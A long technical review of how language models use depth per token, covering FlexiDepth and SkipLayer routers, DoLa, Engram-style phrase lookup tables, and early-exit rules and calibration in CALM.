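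There is fairly good evidence that the default routers skip layers the tokens can do without. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 67.9% to 65.7%, and the average across six benchmarks didn't fall at all. But this depends on the router. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler one that computes its score in a single linear step, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 13.1%, and they found that it gave too few layers to tokens that needed complex computation. Routers can misjudge which tokens are easy, and the mistakes are costly in arithmetic. (The savings are in arithmetic operations only, since FlexiDepth doesn't yet run faster on real hardware.)

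A low layer count also doesn't mean that a token settled early. Among the last 16 layers, tokens mostly went through those at the beginning and end and skipped those in the middle. Use of the middle layers dropped most for copying. Many copied tokens still went through the final layers, which an early exit would have skipped. Luo and colleagues suggest that the final layers turn the hidden state into output, though they note that this needs further study. FlexiDepth's results support giving easy tokens less computation more strongly than they support stopping those tokens at an intermediate layer.

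### How much of this is about fixed phrases

The summary of the FlexiDepth paper states that repetitive tokens and fixed phrases need fewer layers, while tokens that involve computation or high uncertainty need more. The task averages support this for repetition and computation. The paper's evidence for fixed phrases is a few examples, all from answers about one news paragraph on the footballer Yves Bissouma.

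In the summary of that paragraph, the model used fewer layers for "souma" after "Bis" and for "trophy" after "win a". Luo and colleagues call these predictable collocations with low uncertainty, but the prompt contains both "Bissouma" and "win a trophy", so the model could have copied them. For the continuation, they attribute the low layer counts for "Bissouma" and "Blondeau" to the model having memorised the names. "Blondeau" isn't in the prompt, but the continuation uses it twice, so the model could have copied it the second time. Luo and colleagues don't test whether the model had memorised any of these phrases.

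Luo and colleagues repeat the statement on their project page and illustrate it with two maps of layer use, one for a language task and one for a mathematics task. Neither the page nor the paper gives the average layer use for fixed phrases. Researchers could measure it by taking idioms that meet the conditions of Haviv and colleagues, leaving them out of the prompt, and comparing layer use for their last words with that for copied words the model predicts with equal confidence. Luo and colleagues have released their data on layer use, but all six tasks supply the text or numbers that the model works from, so memorised phrases would be hard to isolate.

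An earlier system gives some support from a different kind of training. In SkipLayer, by Zeng, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling*, the routers learn together with the rest of the model from the start. Instead of a price per layer there is a quota. If $r_\ell$ is the share of tokens that run layer $\ell$ and $P$ is the target, training adds a penalty proportional to

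$$\sum_\ell (r_\ell - P)^2$$

With 12 layers and a target of 50%, a token passes through about six layers on average. The learned routers clearly outperformed random skipping at the same target, so their choices carry useful information about which tokens need a layer.

Zeng and colleagues had the 12-layer model answer 500 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and averaged the number of layers skipped for each of 300 frequent tokens. The model skipped the most layers for tokens such as "and", "to", "ed" and "ing", and the fewest for tokens such as "No" and "Paris". The endings "ed" and "ing" complete words already begun, much as "City" completes "New York". "Paris" is likely to be the answer to the question, or its first token. The pattern matches the tuned lens results, although this method doesn't use a lens.

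However, the analysis is brief and averages each token over all its contexts, so it treats "Paris" as an answer the same as "Paris" repeated from the question. It also doesn't separate frequent tokens from predictable ones, and a token like "and" is both.

### Why some names settle late

One well-known result seems to contradict the claim that names settle in early layers. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, "Who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in which year?" The model answered Wole Soyinka, in 1986. At each token of the answer, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the final layer's output distribution and those decoded from earlier layers.

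The divergence became very small from the middle layers onwards for "was", "the", "to" and "in", and also for "first Nigerian" and "Nobel Prize", which the model could copy from the question. It was still very high in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986".

They then looked for the pattern in news sentences with labelled names. For each token, they found the layer whose distribution was furthest from the final one, checking only the embedding and the even-numbered layers. This was the embedding for 75.6% of tokens outside names, but for only 35.6% of tokens in names. It was layer 22 or later for 57.6% of tokens in names, compared with 21.6% of other tokens.

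The layer with the greatest divergence isn't the layer at which a token settles. If the model ends up nearly certain of a name and the early layers all predict something else, the divergence is close to its maximum at every early layer, and tiny differences determine where it peaks. But a late peak does mean that the prediction at that layer was still far from the final one. For a quarter of the tokens in names, the peak was at layer 30, two layers before the end. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels add some noise, because they come from the real text and the model may have predicted a different word. The plain logit lens may also make some predictions appear to settle later than they do.

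DoLa aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The idea is that a plausible wrong answer, such as "Seattle" for the capital of Washington State, is likely at every layer, while the upper layers add the knowledge that raises "Olympia". *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 32% in LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. The share did not change in Llama 3 8B and fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

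Da Silva and colleagues also followed the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. So the account behind DoLa, in which the wrong answer leads from the start and the right one catches up, does not hold for models in general. The observation that names can settle late does not depend on that account. It also agrees with results on MQuAKE, where the first tokens of names took around 25 of 32 layers with a different lens and in other models.

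The two sets of results are compatible if a model needs many layers to choose a name but few to finish it. To answer the question about the Nobel Prize, LLaMA-7B had to choose Soyinka from all the people it could have named. "Nobel Prize" is also a name, but it was already in the question, and it settled by the middle layers. In MQuAKE, the same difference appears within a single name, whose first token needed about 27 layers and whose third needed 12. The news sentences can't confirm this explanation, because Chuang and colleagues counted all the tokens of a name together. Splitting their results into first and later tokens would test it directly.

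A token's position alone doesn't determine how early it settles, because the last digit of a date can require as much retrieval as the first token of a name. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "1986" is four tokens. After "Wole So", the rest of the name is nearly certain even without the question, but after "198", any of ten digits could follow, and the model needs the fact itself to predict the 6.

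## What a built-in phrase lookup table changes

Vicuna 13B took about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. If models generally use early layers to assemble phrases, supplying the phrases directly should free those layers for other work. In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues, from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, tested this with Engram, a large table of vectors for short token sequences. They built the table into a language model and trained the two together.

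### How Engram works

Engram runs at a few chosen layers, before attention. At each position it goes through five steps.

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, including the current one. It treats tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number in a given range, converts each sequence into a row number. About $10^{15}$ three-token sequences are possible, so many have to share a row. Engram therefore uses eight tables for each length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.
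3. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one vector $e_t$ and multiplies it by two learned matrices, which gives a key $k_t = W_K e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V e_t$.
4. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the key and the current hidden state $h_t$.
5. It multiplies the value by the gate, mixes in a little from earlier positions, and adds the result to the hidden state.

The formula for the gate is

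$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Leaving aside learned scale factors, the number in the brackets is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Engram's main model has $d = 2{,}560$, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 gives one below 0.01. If the vectors are unrelated, the gate is 0.5. The gate can thus shut out a vector that doesn't fit the context, for instance because it belongs mainly to another phrase in the same row.

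The row numbers in the lookup table depend only on the tokens, whereas a standard model uses a hidden state to activate its feed-forward memories. A system can therefore fetch the table's rows while earlier layers are still running. When Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory, generation slowed by at most 2.8%.

If the table stores phrases of up to three tokens, it can hold "Princess of Wales" but not "Diana, Princess of Wales". It can supply the title, but the model still needs attention to bring in "Diana" and identify the person.

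### Equal parameters and equal compute

A bigger model usually predicts better, so a fair test has to remove other parameters to make room for the table. Cheng and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, in which a feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and only a few run for each token. The baseline had 72 experts to select from. For the Engram model, they reduced the number to 55 and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

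| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The largest gain in this list is on reasoning, although a table that only stored facts should help most with factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the layers the table frees. Retrieval from long texts also improved. Between models with equal loss before long-text training, the score for finding several planted items in a text rose from 84.2 to 97.0 with the table. They attribute this to attention having less local work to do.

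However, adding a table does not seem to improve reasoning reliably. Alibaba's Qwen team made the same trade in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Loss was lowest with 25% of the parameters in the table, close to the optimum Cheng and colleagues found, but it fell only from 1.202 to 1.197. Benchmark scores did not clearly improve, with BBH going from 65.7 to 65.5 and MMLU from 68.3 to 67.7.

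Engram also skips nothing. Every token still runs through all 30 layers, so any benefit comes as better predictions for the same computation.

### Early predictions and similar representations

To test whether the table lets the model form predictions in earlier layers, Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final distribution. The divergence was lower with the table, and the difference was largest in the early layers. The table could cause this directly, because a row for "play it by" can hold a vector that raises the score of "ear", making the prediction available as soon as the lookup has run.

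The gap would be stronger evidence that memorised continuations need little depth if the curve separated set phrases from other tokens. As it is, common word pairs may account for much of the gap. The table might also just make early hidden states easier for the plain lens to decode.

The second test compared the hidden states of the two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from a set of inputs and computes the dot product between the hidden states of every pair of them at one layer. This gives a matrix $K$, and a layer of the other model gives a matrix $L$ for the same inputs. Then

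$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the entries of two such matrices vary together. CKA is high if both layers place "Princess of Wales" near "Duke of York" and far from "the Milky Way", even if they use different coordinates.

For each layer of the Engram model, the researchers found the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Engram's layer 5 corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline, which they interpret as extra effective depth.

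The averaging makes the first layers look deeper than they are. If a model were compared with itself, layer 1 would at best match layers 1 to 5, which average to 3. This bias is mostly gone by layer 5, where the closest layers would be 3 to 7, so it can't explain a shift of seven layers.

The choice of inputs is a more serious limit. The hidden states came from the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the result is weak evidence about a token like "391". The two models could also arrange their hidden states similarly without having done the same computation. The table retrieves the same vector whenever a phrase occurs, and this alone could group names the way layer 12 of the baseline does. But by layer 12 the baseline has had twelve rounds of attention to collect information from the rest of the text, while the model with the table has had only five by layer 5.

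### Where the table works best

If the table saves the model from rebuilding phrases, it should help most in an early layer. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a smaller, 12-layer model by moving a single table from layer to layer. Loss was 1.808 without the table and 1.770 with it at layer 2, the best position. Layer 1 was slightly worse, presumably because the hidden state had not yet been through attention, so the gate had no context to use. Deeper positions were also worse. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 reduced the loss slightly more, to 1.768.

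The Qwen team ran the same kind of test on a deeper model and got a different answer:

| Layer with the table | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A lookup table at layer 25 lowered the loss as much as one at layer 2, although it comes too late to help the first 24 layers recognise a phrase. The later table could still supply likely next tokens, and here it also added parameters to the model instead of replacing experts. Either of these could account for most of the drop in loss, even if the table freed no early layers for other work.

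In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a lookup table worked better in the middle of their 24-layer model than at the start, and they chose layer 12 for a single table. The best position therefore seems to depend on the model and the form of the table, which weakens the argument based on layer 2.

Two released models do put a table at layer 2, but for engineering reasons. The Qwen team put its table there so that the system can fetch rows while layer 1 is running. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which has 196 billion parameters in its tables, puts them at layers 2 and 15 to balance memory across the hardware during training.

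### Recognising a phrase and predicting its end

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues printed, the gate opened at the last token of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". The phrase is already complete at that point, so these examples show the model using a lookup to recognise it, which will help predict the tokens that follow. To predict "Great" itself, the model would have to use the row for "Alexander the" one position earlier. The design allows this, and the lower divergence in early layers suggests that it happens for some tokens, but the gate examples are not evidence of it.

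The examples also show only some of the gates. The model computes eight per token because it keeps four parallel versions of each hidden state and has tables at two layers. The researchers displayed the gates that followed phrases most closely and note that some of the others had no clear pattern.

In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) saw the same timing with a different kind of table. Their gate peaked on "Great" and "Wales", though at only 0.085 and 0.077. Low gate values don't necessarily mean the table had little influence, because the matrix that produces the value vectors can make those vectors larger to compensate.

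### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the trained table's output and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text.

This test is harsh because the other layers were always trained with the table's output, and without it they received hidden states unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, so they concentrate on the two extremes. But the reading scores suggest that the rest of the network still worked reasonably well, so most of the factual loss probably reflects missing knowledge.

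But the baseline had learned nearly as many facts without a table. The Engram model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15, while the baseline scored 48.8. Training with a table seems to have moved facts into it that would otherwise have gone into the experts. The test shows where the Engram model stores its facts, but it doesn't measure how many layers an ordinary model uses to retrieve them.

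*Think Twice* (2026) describes two other models that learned to close the gates on their Engram-style table, so that removing it did almost no harm. Their first two layers already contained small convolutions, which combine each token with the three before it. The report attributes the result to these convolutions having done the table's work before its first lookup. If so, assembling a short phrase takes little computation and uses only nearby tokens, as the argument about stored phrases assumes. But a model with suitable early layers can do this without a table, so adding one frees up little capacity in its layers.

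### Results in other designs

Yang and colleagues changed how the table stores its content. Each row of FactorEngram holds weights for a shared set of vectors, and each of these vectors has its own gate. For "the bank", the context could then admit the vectors related to money and block those related to rivers. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, on Wikipedia text:

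| Model size without tables | No table | Engram | FactorEngram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 23.19 | 22.29 | 21.29 |
| 1 billion parameters | 15.57 | 15.60 | 15.57 |

The benefit disappeared in the larger model, even though the tables added 2 billion parameters. The larger model also trained on four times as much text, so it may have learned the common phrases well enough without the tables. FactorEngram kept a large advantage in finding a planted sentence in a long text, with 44.2% against 25.7% on the hardest version. Yang and colleagues' reproduction of Engram scored 16.6%, so the claim that a phrase table frees attention for distant text doesn't hold for every design.

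A third follow-up, *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), stores no phrases. It averages the embeddings of the last two or three tokens and adds the result to the hidden state at a few layers, with a gate that closes if the cosine similarity is negative. Adding this to six finished models without further training raised their average scores over ten benchmarks by 0.98 to 1.72 points. The averaged embedding for "Princess of Wales" would be the same if the words came in another order, so it contains no knowledge of the title. Accordingly, PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points, while scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by up to 6.6. If reasoning scores can rise without stored phrases, the Engram model's higher reasoning scores are weaker evidence that storing phrases in its table freed layers.

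Lngram comes closest to testing depth itself. It derives its row numbers from hidden states instead of tokens. It reduces each hidden state to a series of ones and zeros, groups these into symbols, and looks up sequences of two or three symbols. In a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters, the middle layers resembled layers two or three places deeper in the baseline, a smaller shift than Engram's seven. Zheng and colleagues then removed one layer from the model with the table and trained it again.

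| Model | Layers | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 51.5 |
| Engram | 24 | 52.3 |
| Lngram | 24 | 52.9 |
| Lngram | 23 | 52.1 |

The 23-layer model still beat the baseline on average, though it did worse on MMLU and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The MMLU difference means little because both models, at 23.0% and 24.4%, scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the table in place, removing a layer lowered performance by 0.8 points, so the layer was still useful. Testing whether the table made it less necessary would also require removing a layer from the baseline and checking whether performance drops by more than 0.8 points.

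## The argument from low uncertainty to early exit

Engram makes phrases cheaper to recognise, but its model still runs every layer for every token. Early exit keeps the phrases in the ordinary weights and tries to save the layers that come after retrieval. For a token such as "ear" after "play it by", the argument goes as follows:

1. The preceding tokens nearly determine the next one.
2. The model can retrieve that token in a few layers.
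3. Once the token has a clear lead, the remaining layers will not displace it.
4. An exit rule can recognise the lead at the intermediate layer.

So the token may exit at that layer.

If retrieval is slow, the token becomes the top candidate only in a late layer, so the system saves little computation, but the text stays the same. If a clear lead doesn't last, or the exit rule misjudges it, the system outputs a wrong token and has to continue the text from it. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that the model can process later tokens well enough without the keys and values that the skipped layers would have written.

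### Cues that override the phrase

"Abraham" is usually followed by "Lincoln", but in an essay on the psychology of motivation it is probably followed by "Maslow". In a children's story where animals fall from the sky, "it's raining cats and" might continue with "cows". Premise 1 can still hold if it refers to the whole context, since the essay determines "Maslow" about as firmly as other texts determine "Lincoln". But the examples then create a problem for premise 3. Google DeepMind's experiment suggested that early layers rely mostly on the last few tokens. If the essay mentioned motivation 300 tokens ago, an intermediate layer could assign "Lincoln" a high probability before attention brings in the cue that rules it out.

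More context can also make a prediction worse. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples with wrong labels and asked them to classify a new text. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell, an effect known as overthinking. On most datasets, and over a wide range of thresholds, a model that exited early was more accurate than the full model. The later layers changed the leading answer, contrary to premise 3, but exiting before they did so improved accuracy. Whether an exit is safe therefore depends on whether the goal is to match the full model or to answer correctly.

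### Slow retrieval

The next token in well-known phrases and facts can become a model's top prediction at very different depths. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives three examples from a 12-layer model. "Lincoln" is the top prediction after the word "Abraham" from the first layer, "moon" overtakes "planet" in the eleventh, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, leads only after the twelfth. Early exit can save no layers on "second", even though the fact is very familiar.

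Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found that models reach their answers late even on easy questions. They applied the logit lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer at which the rank of the final answer improved most. This was layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 32 of 40 in IBM's Granite, each on three of the four question sets. Before that layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25, the same layer at which it reached its answers to graduate-level questions.

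For these tokens, depth seems to depend more on the answer format than on the difficulty of the question. The model may have worked out the answer earlier and only converted it into a letter at that layer, but an early exit has to output the letter. This doesn't refute the argument for "ear", because premise 2 only has to hold for the tokens that exit.

### How large a lead has to be

Let $a$ be the leading token at the exit layer and $b$ any rival. Softmax divides $e^{z_a}$ and $e^{z_b}$ by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

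$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

This log ratio is the margin. If the remaining layers change the two logits by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, then $a$ still leads $b$ at the end only if

$$(z_a - z_b) + (\delta_a - \delta_b) > 0$$

To change the greedy choice, the layers must therefore raise some rival's logit relative to that of $a$ by at least the margin between them. If $a$ has a probability of 0.97 and its closest rival 0.001, the margin is $\ln 970 \approx 6.9$. If their probabilities are 0.26 and 0.24, it is only 0.08.

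Suppose 12 layers remain and none of them shifts the relative logits by more than 0.5. The total shift is then at most 6, so a margin of 6.9 is safe, but a margin of 0.08 could disappear if each layer shifted them by only 0.007 in the wrong direction.

The argument depends on later layers making bounded changes, and the architecture doesn't provide a useful bound. With the plain logit lens, each logit is the product of a row $w$ of the output matrix and the normalised hidden state $u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

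$$|\delta_a - \delta_b| \le \lVert w_a - w_b\rVert \, \lVert u_L - u_\ell\rVert$$

where $\ell$ is the exit layer and $L$ the last one. Leaving aside learned scale factors, normalisation gives $u$ a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 40 in a model of width 1,600. Two such vectors can be up to 80 apart. If $w_a - w_b$ has a length of 2, the shift could be as large as 160.

Even when $u_\ell$ and $u_L$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, they are 5.7 apart, which allows the margin to shift by up to 11.3, enough to overturn a margin of 6.9. Wei and colleagues accordingly treat similarity between the exit layer's hidden state and the final layer's as necessary for early exit but not sufficient. A small change can overturn the margin if it points from one token's row towards the other's.

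Trained models may still make small enough changes in practice. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) decoded the running sum and the layers' contributions separately while a model translated German. The top candidates in the running sum were stable, whereas those in the contributions varied widely and had much lower probabilities. So most layers after the middle are unlikely to change the top candidate when its lead is large, though the last few might.

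### Leads as forecasts

Premise 3 can also rest on averages instead of a bound for every token. Suppose the decoded probabilities match the final ones on average, so that wherever a token has a probability of 0.97 at the exit layer, its final probability averages 0.97. The token can lose first place only if its final probability falls to 0.5 or less. This can happen at no more than 6% of such positions, since $0.06 \times 0.5 + 0.94 \times 1 = 0.97$. To lower that limit to 1%, the token would need a probability of 0.995 at the exit layer. Training a tuned lens encourages this match, but a plain logit lens has no such training.

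*Just on Time* (2026) derives a related bound for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. If the system fixes a token once its probability is at least $\tau$ times the runner-up's, that token adds at most $2/(1+\tau)$ to the error from stopping. The bound is 0.2% for a ratio of 970, but when the top two probabilities are 0.26 and 0.24, it is 96%, which is too loose to be useful. The bound doesn't cover the error from badly calibrated probabilities, and that error can remain however high $\tau$ is.

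Koyuncu (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit*, proves a result for a single artificial neuron that answers yes or no. The neuron first computes a partial score from its largest weights. If the score is far enough from zero, it answers at once; otherwise it adds the remaining weights. Let $q$ be the share of weights left out at first and $s$ the share of computation saved on average. In the limit of very many inputs, the neuron can achieve this saving with an extra error of at most

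$$\left(\frac{2s}{q}\right)^{A}, \qquad A = \frac{0.5}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is 1 if the partial and full computations agree perfectly and the full neuron makes no errors. With $q = 0.4$ and a saving of 15%, the extra error is at most 2.6% if $\rho = 0.98$ and at most 47% if $\rho = 0.9$. The true error may be much lower, because the bound isn't tight. Still, the safety of a confident partial result can depend strongly on how well it agrees with the full one.

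In real models, some tokens take the lead and then lose it in later layers. In *Darkness Visible*, the correct next token led at some layer for 47% of 204,800 tokens under the tuned lens, but after the last layer for only 39%. So about one in six correct tokens that had been in the lead lost it by the end. Many of these leads were probably narrow, or were default guesses like "the", most of which later layers replace.

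A better test is to sort tokens by confidence. Kaplan (2026) did this in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, using a trained lens halfway through the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. He counted an early token as acceptable if it was in the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Among the most confident tenth of tokens, 99% were acceptable in arithmetic problems and 92% in explanatory prose. Among the least confident tenth, the figures were 32% and 6%. High confidence is therefore a good sign that an early token is acceptable, but not a guarantee, especially in prose.

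### Sampling

The margin protects only the greedy choice, but many systems sample from the nucleus instead. Suppose "ear" has a probability of 0.70 at the exit layer and 0.97 at the last layer, and 30 other tokens share the rest equally at each layer. The nucleus contains only "ear" at the last layer, but at the exit layer it also contains 20 of the other tokens, and sampling picks one of them 22% of the time.

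### Four exit rules

Premise 4 requires a test that the system can apply before it knows the final answer. There are four common kinds:

- **Top-two gap.** The token exits if $p_1 - p_2$, the difference between the two highest decoded probabilities, reaches a threshold. Some systems use $p_1$ alone.
- **Entropy.** The token exits if intermediate entropy falls below a threshold.
- **Hidden-state similarity.** The token exits if the cosine similarity between the hidden states after two successive layers is high enough. This test doesn't need the output matrix.
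- **Trained classifier.** A small classifier reads the hidden state and estimates the chance that the current top token matches the final one.

A made-up eight-layer model receives the prompt "We have no plan, so let's play it by". At every layer, 100 tokens other than "ear" share the remaining probability equally.

| Layer | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Margin (logits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
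| 1 | "the" 0.30 | "a" 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 5.28 |
| 2 | "the" 0.40 | "ear" 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.08 | 4.87 |
| 3 | "the" 0.45 | "ear" 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 3.53 |
| 4 | "ear" 0.50 | "the" 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.81 |
| 5 | "ear" 0.80 | "the" 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| 6 | "ear" 0.93 | "the" 0.02 | 0.91 | 3.84 | 0.76 |
| 7 | "ear" 0.96 | "the" 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.56 | 0.47 |
| 8 | "ear" 0.97 | "the" 0.005 | 0.965 | 5.27 | 0.38 |

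The system checks the gap after each layer and exits once it meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it exits at layer 6, outputs "ear" and skips two layers. With a threshold of 0.5, it exits at layer 5 and skips three. With a threshold of 0.3, it exits at layer 2 and outputs "the", which is wrong.

The margin is 2.08 at both layer 2 and layer 5, so a rule based on the margin alone could not distinguish the wrong top token from the right one. The gap and the entropy differ between the two layers because they also depend on the top token's probability. But they can be too strict for flat distributions. If the top token has probability 0.2 and the next has 0.001, the top token is well ahead, but the gap is only 0.199.

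Kaplan compared the rules on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The top probability, the gap and the entropy gave almost the same results. At equal exit rates, their shares of acceptable tokens differed by about two percentage points. Similarity between successive hidden states did no better than chance, which fits the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, since the bound does not depend on direction. A classifier applied to the hidden state did better than similarity but worse than the three measures based on probabilities. However, computing these three measures requires multiplying the hidden state by the output matrix, which takes about as much computation as nine layers in this model and 2.4 layers in a 7-billion-parameter one.

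### Confidence that comes too early

An exit rule assumes that low entropy at an intermediate layer means the model is close to its answer. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to measure how entropy changes through the layers of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the end. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar entropy curves when plotted against relative depth.

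Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as expansion, in which probability spreads over more candidate tokens, and a fall as pruning. They counted how many of the top tokens were needed to reach 60% of the probability. In four models, changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. A rule that stops at the first low-entropy layer could therefore stop a Llama model before the right tokens are among its candidates.

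The low entropy in the first layers may partly arise because the logit lens decodes the input token in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often gives this token a very high probability, so an exit rule based on the lens could predict with near certainty that "Barack" follows "Barack". Gupta and colleagues also note that the common words that rank first in early layers under the tuned lens are a minority of the top predictions under the logit lens. Training an output for each layer should remove much of this false confidence, but it can't supply context that attention has not yet brought in.

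Ali and colleagues also skipped layers while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In most of the Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose also did more harm than skipping layers where it fell, but in one it did less. If the largest rise in a Llama model comes near the start, the result may only show that early layers are essential, as Chang and Bergen's work also suggests. The experiment used random skipping as its comparison, which doesn't control for a layer's position.

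In an appendix, they suggest that entropy at each layer could measure how memorisation is distributed over depth, and note that entropy doesn't steadily rise or fall across layers. The link between entropy and memorisation is imprecise because it treats a model's entropy as its average surprisal on real text, and the two differ when the model is confidently wrong.

### How CALM sets its threshold

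The best-known early-exit system for text generation is CALM, which Schuster, Fisch and colleagues introduced in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. They used a version of Google's T5 with eight decoder layers, which generate the output. Unlike most language models, this one was trained with a prediction loss at every layer, with more weight on later layers, so its intermediate layers learned to predict tokens directly.

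To measure how much early exit could save, an ideal rule was given the final layer's top token and stopped at the first layer whose top token matched it. When summarising news articles, it used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers per token, and ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. For each skipped layer, the system copied the hidden state from the exit layer and computed new keys and values from it. When it copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. For this model and task, skipping layers did little harm to later tokens, but only when the missing states were suitably replaced.

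A real rule makes mistakes, and even rare ones add up. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one change. Not all changes matter, since "the concert was long and wonderful" is as good as "wonderful and long". CALM therefore sets a limit on how much the complete text may differ from the full model's, and looks for the lowest threshold that meets it:

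1. The user chooses a measure of difference between 0 and 1, a tolerance $\delta$ for its average, and an acceptable risk $\epsilon$ of choosing a bad threshold, such as 5%.
2. The system starts with a high threshold and generates texts for $n$ calibration prompts, both with early exit and with all layers.
3. It computes the average difference $\hat{E}$ and tests the hypothesis that the true average exceeds $\delta$. One valid p-value is $e^{-2n(\delta-\hat{E})^2}$ when $\hat{E}$ is below $\delta$.
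4. If the p-value is at most $\epsilon$, the threshold passes and the system tries the next lower one. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passed, it runs all layers.

With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.007 and passes. A difference of 0.07 gives 0.17 and fails, although 0.07 is below the tolerance. With 100 prompts, this formula would reject every threshold, even one that produced no differences at all. (CALM uses a somewhat stronger test.)

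The procedure replaces premises 3 and 4 with a weaker claim. Some leads may be lost and the rule may misjudge some tokens, as long as the average damage stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, CALM used the following number of layers per token:

| Exit rule | Summaries | English to French | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
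| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Ideal rule | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The figures for the ideal rule show how much a real rule misses, though they don't come from the calibration procedure. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the ideal rule also stops when an early layer predicts "the" and happens to be right, which no real rule could detect. The gap rule needs so many multiplications with the output matrix that decoding the summaries took more than twice as much arithmetic as running all the layers. Decoding was still an estimated 1.41 times as fast overall, partly because the next layer can start while the system computes the gap.

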